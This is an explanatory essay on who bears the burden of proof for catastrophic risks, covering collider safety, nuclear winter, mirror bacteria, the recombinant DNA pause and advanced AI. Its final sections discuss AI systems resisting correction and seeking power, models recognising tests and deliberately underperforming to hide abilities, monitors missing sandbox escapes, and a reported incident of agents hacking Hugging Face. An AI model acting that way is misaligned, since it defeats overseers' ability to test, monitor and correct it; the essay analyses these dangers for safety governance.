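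Physicists had handled the question casually before. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large.

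Kent proposed a standard based on British rules for storing nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people. He argued that, to be consistent, the yearly risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 1,000 trillion. If future lives count equally, it should be another 10 million times lower.

Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

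Kent is right that most of these limits are not reassuring by themselves, but his own standard is harder to defend. It leaves out what people gain from the experiment, as he partly concedes, even though the threshold for stopping an activity depends on what people would lose by stopping it. It is also doubtful that anyone could show a risk to be so small, because their argument could contain mistakes.

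### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

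Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it does. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

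A flaw could also mean that the report overstated the risk. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it could rise by far more. Correcting for a possible flaw hardly matters when the reported risk is 10%.

Serious flaws are common enough to make the point practical. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if readers examined them all as closely as those in the top journals. The CERN group's strangelet calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. They sort the possible mistakes into three kinds:

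- The theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
- The model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected between 4 and 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The arithmetic can be wrong. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

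In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us even if most planets like it had been destroyed. They allowed for this by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

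The obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Some statistics are available for estimating the chance that an argument is flawed, but Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the answer depends heavily on that number.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
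| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger. After theorists undermined CERN's 1999 claim about black holes, several other things would still have had to go wrong for anyone to be hurt. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 may therefore be much too high for the LHC, and someone who chose 1 in a million instead would have little reason to worry. Ord and colleagues answer that such a low figure needs its own argument.

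The calculation is good evidence against taking "one in a billion" at face value, but it cannot provide a better estimate. Ord and colleagues note that even someone who thinks their method has a 90% chance of being mistaken should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could end the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

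The formula is more useful as a guide to improving a safety case. If a second argument is also wrong one time in 1,000, independently of the first, both will fail only one time in a million. In the example, that reduces the contribution from error to one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way, with successive arguments from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of stars. But the arguments from charge and from stars both assume that cosmic rays would already have made such black holes, so a mistake about cosmic rays could weaken both.

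In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent suggested that one team make the case for safety and another play devil's advocate. He observed that physicists usually ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, a habit that saves time in ordinary research but is dangerous when the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the planet.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be treated as the final safety assessment. CERN went ahead, and the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010. The absence of a disaster since then is stronger evidence against a sudden catastrophe than against a slow one, because some of the hypothetical black holes would take thousands of years or more to grow.

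### Who checked, and who could have stopped the machine?

Almost everyone able to check CERN's argument had some connection to CERN. Johnson cites CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. All five members of the group that wrote its final safety report, including Michelangelo Mangano, came from its theory division. Steven Giddings did not work at CERN, but he was expecting a visiting post there. In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on a safety report, called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he added that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

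These connections were a good reason for outsiders to test the argument, which they could do because CERN published it. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga did so in 2008 and claimed that a danger remained. Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all.

Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that she took it seriously and wrote that it reflected "disagreement among scientists". Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). They held that Wagner had to show a credible threat of harm and that a speculative fear was not enough. They added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and could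 not have stopped the collider.

A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to keep the LHC at the energies of older colliders until someone had refuted the warnings by experiment or observation. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, accepted part of her reasoning. The judges said that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that scientists must have "practically excluded" an apocalyptic outcome before the state supports an experiment.

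She lost because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. Some of her argument relied on ideas that nobody had published or even outlined. The judges held that she had to support her warning and could not ask the state to refute it instead, however terrible the harm she described. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster it might cause.

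The German ruling divides the burden sensibly. Someone who warns of a catastrophe must supply a mechanism that experts can examine (a burden of production), and the government must then rule out the catastrophe in practice. This deals with invented threats without requiring critics to prove a disaster. Its weakness is that the judges left the scientific assessment to the government, which could accept the majority view of physicists. Live Science reports that a later German ruling found a hazard impossible in view of CERN's own safety reports.

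### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would block much of the sunlight. Carl Sagan and four colleagues then put smoke and dust into a simple climate model and reported in *Science* in December 1983 that a war using several thousand megatons could cool the land to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, about 1% of the world's arsenals, could keep land temperatures below freezing for months if the bombs fell on cities.

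The default favoured those who doubted the warning, because governments would keep their weapons unless someone persuaded them otherwise. At the end of October, before the journal published the paper, Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and presented them at a large public conference in Washington. About 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting that spring, but other researchers could not yet read the full paper. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that the danger began at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads and that governments should reduce their arsenals below that level.

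The 1983 model had no oceans, winds or seasons, and it spread the smoke evenly. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model in which the sea supplied warmth and rain washed out part of the smoke. They found that a war in July would cool the northern continents by about 10 to 15°C for a few weeks. They dismissed the idea that the climate effects could wipe out humanity, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Such cold during the growing season could still ruin harvests, and an international study in 1985 had concluded that hunger might kill more people than the bombs.

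In 1991, as war approached in the Persian Gulf, Sagan and Richard Turco, his co-author on the 1983 paper, warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt the monsoon and damage Asian harvests. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke blocked out daylight nearby and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, and the predicted harm to Asia did not occur. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print.

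The Kuwait fires tested one part of the argument, how high smoke rises. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. The result was good evidence that scattered oil fires do not lift much soot that high, but weaker evidence about a burning city, where many fires can merge and drive hot air upwards much more strongly. In 2017 smoke from wildfires in western Canada entered the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and made it rise further over the next two months. That supports the theory, though there was far less smoke than the amount assumed for a war.

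Researchers still disagree about how much soot from a nuclear war would rise high enough to last. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues have calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause worldwide famine. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a city fire in more detail and found that little of the soot would rise that high. Robock and his colleagues replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Both sides have interests in the debate, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock campaigns against them. Better evidence about how cities burn could narrow the dispute.

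In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, it was to cover wars from small regional conflicts to large ones between major powers, but exclude fallout. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the causal chain, in how fires burn and what they emit, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. The committee did not declare either side of the debate right. It recommended that US agencies support projects in which several research groups compare their models.

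The committee also warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. Suppose the final harm depends on five quantities multiplied together, such as the amount of fuel that burns and the share of the soot that rises. If each could be half or double its best estimate, the result could be from 1/32 to 32 times the best estimate. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical error would be a factor of about five.

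The US nuclear weapons agency paid the National Academies for the study. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Studying a fuller range would be useful, because earlier studies often assumed very large amounts of smoke. But military planners would be wrong to ignore the extreme cases, which may account for most of the expected deaths.

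### Did Sagan's campaign help?

Sagan's publicity brought quick scrutiny, and within three years other scientists had built better models and corrected the 1983 results. This might have taken much longer if the paper had stayed in a specialist journal. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research encouraged him to seek disarmament. His statement is weak evidence of influence, because he also had economic and political reasons to disarm, and politicians like to credit science for their decisions.

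The campaign also had drawbacks. Sagan had attached a political demand to the first results, so the milder results of 1986 looked like a defeat for disarmament as well as a correction to a model. The Kuwait forecast then gave critics an example they could still cite decades later. Acceptance of the science did not produce the policy Sagan wanted either. In 1985 the US Department of Defense conceded that a nuclear winter was possible, but used that possibility to argue for deterrence and missile defence.

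Publicising the danger early seems justified, since a delay could have been disastrous and investigating it required few resources. The threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads was a mistake, because a model without oceans or winds could not support such a specific figure. Sagan could have told the public that the first calculations were alarming and might change, and argued for disarmament separately. Some of the damage to his credibility would probably have happened anyway, because opponents of arms control had their own reasons to attack him.

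### Mirror organisms

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Living things make their proteins from left-handed building blocks and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and scientists who have studied the question think it would take at least a decade.

Immune defences depend heavily on the shape of molecules. When a microbe invades, enzymes cut its proteins into pieces that immune cells inspect, which helps the body make antibodies. Those enzymes fit left-handed proteins and would probably fail to cut mirror ones. In experiments on mice, some mirror-image proteins provoked little or no antibody response. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might struggle to attack mirror bacteria for similar reasons. If so, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and keep spreading.

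In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support attempts and gave their reasons in a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

This reverses the burden of proof, as drug approval does, but there is no equivalent of a small trial on volunteers. Researchers can safely study how immune cells react to isolated mirror molecules, and such experiments could easily strengthen the warning by showing that one defence after another fails. Showing that a mirror organism is safe would be much harder, because a defence that works against one molecule in a dish may not stop a living organism that multiplies and evolves. Supporters of the proposal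 should therefore say what evidence would change their minds, or "unless compelling evidence emerges" will amount to a permanent ban.

Some critics argue that mirror bacteria might starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists behind the warning answer that some nutrients have no handedness, though nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would live on them. Other critics think it is premature to forbid something so far off. But a project is easier to give up before companies and careers depend on it. Most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules rather than living cells, so scientists would lose little by stopping, and less evidence of danger is needed to justify it.

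The strongest disagreement is about how far the restrictions should reach. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 2024 proposal would not restrict research on them, but Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes such molecules, warned in *Nature* in 2025 against letting fear of mirror life hold it back. Everyone involved could accept a ban on mirror bacteria and still disagree about which earlier steps come too close to creating them.

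So far the response has produced recommendations but no laws. In February 2025 many participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, supported the call not to create mirror life. Later that year, scientists at conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed where to set limits on the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life when it moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and noted that governments had no agreed plan to deal with it.

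### The pause on recombinant DNA

The organisers of the 2025 meeting chose Asilomar because biologists had met there 50 years earlier to discuss another danger that nobody had observed. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how some of them wrote to the heads of the US academies that no hazard had been established but that prudence required considering one. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone can tell, everyone did.

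The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to each experiment's estimated risk. They also recommended using safer strains of bacteria and continued to defer the most worrying work, such as experiments with DNA from dangerous microbes. These recommendations became the basis of American regulation. Over the following years, researchers gained experience with the less risky experiments, no disaster followed, and officials relaxed the rules.

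Biologists could move step by step because most of the experiments used weakened bacteria, and immune defences and natural competitors could handle any that escaped. Mirror bacteria might not allow a safe first step like this. The 2024 proposal would forbid even versions designed not to survive outside the laboratory, because one failure could cause a disaster.

Critics of the Asilomar conference complained about who took part. The participants were about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological weapons and gene therapy. Sundaram notes that this raises the question of whether the scientists acted early partly to avoid stricter rules from outside. The same problem is harder in mirror biology, because the few people who understand it best include those who would most like to continue the research, and somebody will have to judge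 whether their evidence of safety is compelling.

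## Who should have to prove what about advanced AI?

Biologists can still decide not to make a mirror bacterium, but AI companies already sell the systems that worry people and replace them with more capable ones every few months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many academics in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen, in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, predicted that the statement would provoke more backlash than agreement, and objected first to the word "extinction".

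### What the warning claims

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, which they say AI might cause in two ways. People might misuse AI, for instance to design a lethal virus, or AI systems might escape human control while pursuing goals that conflict with people's interests.

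The argument about loss of control begins with the risk that a system will end up with a goal its developers did not intend, because it is hard to specify exactly what people want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system may resist correction. If AI systems also design better AI systems, their abilities could soon far exceed those of the people trying to correct them.

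| Claim | Had anyone observed it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI agents take harmful actions that nobody authorised | Yes, on a small scale |
| Developers cannot reliably prevent this in much more capable systems | No, because such systems do not exist yet, though prevention has sometimes failed in current ones |
| People permanently lose the ability to stop or correct AI systems | No |
| Humanity dies out as a result | No |

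Extinction from AI is an unverified risk that is hard to test. It is separate from biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy, which people have already documented.

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of language technology researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of extinction consider the probability unclear rather than high.

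### Cowen asks for a model

In April 2023 Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), for a peer-reviewed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is fairly high. He had already asked GPT-4 and a number of well-informed people, and found nothing that satisfied him. He argued that if the chance of disaster were even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that people who doubt a forecast about COVID or the climate can inspect a model's assumptions and test them against data. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an interview from that May, summarises another of his worries, that people would give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a far from certain risk.

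This demand imposes a burden of production, and it is fair. Charney's group wrote down its assumptions about carbon dioxide, so other scientists could challenge them. Cowen also asked readers what they would infer from the lack of such papers. The answer depends on how likely researchers were to write one if the danger was real, and in 2023 most people working on the problem published on websites instead of in journals.

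Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that his field had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case that advanced AI is dangerous. But he doubted a formal model would help much. He thought anyone who found the danger credible should agree to investigate it, whether they put its probability at 10% or 90%. Ngo is right about investigating, but a government considering a ban needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

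Several models did exist by then. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra had compared the computing power of brains and machines to estimate when AI might match human abilities, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI might improve after that. Neither calculated whether such systems would harm anyone. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) describes an attempt to do so by the blogger Rohit Krishnan. He adapted the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of factors to estimate how many civilisations astronomers might detect.

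The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published a much more careful calculation of the same kind. He estimated the probability that each of six things would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
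| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each lowers the result to about 1.6%, and adding 10 points to each (with the last capped at 100%) raises it to about 13%. Carlsmith had no measurements to help him choose between these sets of numbers, which may be why Cowen, who had seen this paper, said it was not close to what he wanted.

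One reader replied that 10 million years ago, nobody could have modelled the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, only a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. Another reader built a small model in which AI systems at first became better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeded people's capacity to oversee them. The reader said the model was cool but not actual evidence, and Cowen agreed. They were right, because such a model only shows what follows from its assumptions.

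Climate models rest on measured physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of what goals a trained AI system will have. Cowen's standard may therefore be impossible to meet at present, even if the danger is real. His challenge is a good reason to write the argument out in steps, as Carlsmith did, but the lack of a better model is weak evidence about whether advanced AI is safe.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

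Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base any decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past cases, but no past case involves AI extinction or anything similar enough. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say amounts to feelings dressed up as numbers.

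A forecaster's good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill with very rare ones. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government which restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they can examine, not just a stranger's hunch.

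Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures are weak, but some decisions do not depend on whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Suppose we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, a total loss of $8,000 trillion. Requiring outside audits might cost $10 billion and prevent 1% of that loss. The audits would then be justified if the chance of the loss were above about 0.01%, which is well below both estimates. A worldwide halt might cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, and prevent half of the loss. It would be justified only if the chance were above 2.5%, so the experts' figure would support a halt and the superforecasters' figure would not. These inputs are invented, but in general only the cheaper measures are justified under both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of views about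 the risk.

### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

Cowen had argued more broadly in March 2023 that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He considered extinction, like every other future, a "distant possibility", and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it comforting that they didn't know what to expect.

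Alexander also looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that AI probably will not threaten humanity because inventions almost never have. But someone could equally say that more intelligent human species have tended to replace less intelligent ones, and choosing between these comparisons needs its own argument. Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander replied that listing more ways the aliens could be friendly does not make an attack less likely.

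Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will rule everyone" and "AI will leave everyone alone", a total of 150% for three incompatible futures. He based his own estimate of 33% on years of thought about the question rather than on this rule, and other people cannot easily check it.

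Cowen's argument is better as a claim about the default. Societies that allowed new technologies have mostly done well, so he would allow AI unless somebody shows good reason to stop. This position is coherent and puts the burden of proof on those who warn. But it assumes that AI resembles the printing press in the respect that matters, which is whether people could correct a serious mistake.

### Price's complaint about *Nature*

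In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. It called such talk fearmongering and suggested that the talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Price replied that the journal had dismissed a danger without the expertise to do so. The people raising the alarm included leading figures such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. By Price's "big bang, low bar" principle, those who dismissed the danger carried the heavier burden of proof, even if they were experts. NASA had officials whose job was to listen to the *Challenger* engineers, though they did it badly. In 2023 no institution had that job for AI, so Price thought the responsibility spread to others with influence, including journals.

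Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in AI that generates text and images rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings had caused the increase. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also fund work on both extinction risk and present harms.

Price is right that *Nature* needed a better reason than the existence of other problems. But he goes too far when he takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Airlines have accident records, and it is unclear what would count as one "flight" for AI. A company also could not demonstrate so small a risk because, as with colliders, the chance of a mistake in its argument would be greater than one in 10 million.

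Experts of equal standing also disagree. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio both warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun dismisses the idea. He thinks language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers will build limits into any system that does. He has compared regulating superhuman AI now with regulating jet airliners in 1925. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the danger "very unlikely and speculative" and doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

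If LeCun is right about language models, restricting them would barely reduce the risk of extinction, so that risk could not justify the restrictions. But he expects people to build human-level AI by another route, so the same question would arise later about those systems. Aviation also became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

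### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose shifting the burden of proof to developers. A regulator would list the dangers and set a maximum probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its work kept each risk below the maximum. Their illustrative maximums include 1 in 100,000 each for losing control of AI systems and for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. They do not specify a time period for these probabilities.

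The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the designer of an American reactor must show that serious damage to the core would occur less than once in 10,000 years. The usual reasons for reversing the burden of proof apply strongly to advanced AI. Developers hold most of the evidence, as France did in the dispute that Judge Weeramantry wrote about, and they profit from a risk that everyone shares.

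The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to calculating the number. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how they connect. Nobody can take a language model apart like that. Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence a developer could offer instead, and admit that each has gaps:

- *Behaviour.* Testers look for dangerous outputs. But a model may recognise that it is in a test, and clever prompts still defeat most safeguards.
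- *Internal workings.* Researchers try to read a model's reasoning from its internal activity. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no case where this had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.
- *Design.* Developers could prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. There were few such proofs for leading systems.

### A safety case taken apart

A developer would present such evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases.

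OpenAI has described what it would want in a safety case for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The overall claim would be that the model will not do serious harm outside the laboratory during the training run, and four smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot get out | Isolated virtual machines with no live internet access, which other models try to break out of | The test attacks were as good as the model's own would be |
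| Monitors will notice an attempt | Automated checks of actions and written reasoning | The model's reasoning stays readable and honest |
| Staff or software will stop it in time | The run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert | The harm takes longer than the response |
| The model is unlikely to try | Tests of its behaviour during training | It behaves the same when it is not in a test |

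OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and the company's September guidelines set out the safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, by which time a fast attack could be over.

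The first assumption is weaker than it looks. Suppose models make 10,000 attempts to break out and all fail. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 attempts would succeed. If the run gives the model a million opportunities and it tries every time, a success rate within that limit could still mean up to 300 escapes.

The other claims are meant to cover such failures, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 and monitors miss one escape in 20, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 20,000. But a model skilful enough to escape may also be good at hiding it. If monitors miss half of all escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000.

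The weakest assumption is that the model behaves the same in and out of tests, because the other three claims partly rely on it. OpenAI would use versions of the model from the same training run to attack the sandbox. This is sensible because an older model might be less skilled. But a model that conceals its abilities would deliberately attack weakly and find nothing. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety case should therefore explain how it would detect that a model is hiding its abilities.

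### Can people assess a system more capable than themselves?

Engineers have never written a safety case for a machine that might understand it better than they do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

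Researchers have some ways to approach the problem. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains an AI system on a task they do not fully understand, and an expert then checks whether the system learned the task or only how to please the novice. OpenAI similarly used a GPT-2-sized model to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. Wasil and colleagues suggest training many models that behave identically in tests, though some are deceptive, and asking developers to identify the deceptive ones from their internal activity. People can also check mathematical proofs that they could not have found.

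These methods let assessors practice on cases where somebody already knows the answer. A deceptive model that researchers built on purpose may be easier to catch than one that arose by accident, and once a system surpasses the experts, nobody can fill their role. So the objection is correct for systems far more capable than people, but that does not mean developers should be free to build them. Supporters of a reversed burden should admit openly that it forbids building such a system until somebody can write a convincing safety case for it, much as the 2024 proposal on mirror organisms would forbid creating those organisms.

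A rule could avoid becoming a permanent ban if it required developers to justify only the next modest increase in capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes roughly this. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of thresholds, and the first would concern whether people can still monitor the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A company could therefore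 pass a dangerous threshold without its score showing it.

### How long should policy wait for evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI models more advanced than any that existed at the time. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. Around the same time, a group of American academics, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, called for "evidence-based" AI policy.

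Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence should guide policy, but warned that requiring strong proof before any regulation protects whoever benefits from delay, as it once protected tobacco and oil companies. AI companies also choose which evidence to publish, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened. Casper and his colleagues therefore recommended rules meant mainly to produce evidence, such as requirements to register large models, document risks and protect employees who report problems. Bommasani's group wanted several similar measures, including more testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups mostly disagree about what to do when evidence of a danger would come too late to act on.

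The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts wrote, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The choice between false alarms and missed dangers is harder with AI because its abilities improve faster than researchers can study them. The report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less informative.

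Faced with this dilemma, companies have sometimes put the burden of proof on themselves. According to the report, several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that a novice could do it, but adding safeguards was a smaller sacrifice than withholding the models, so weak evidence was enough to justify them.

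### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused work in which its leading models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and assessed each kind of task before letting it resume. In November OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

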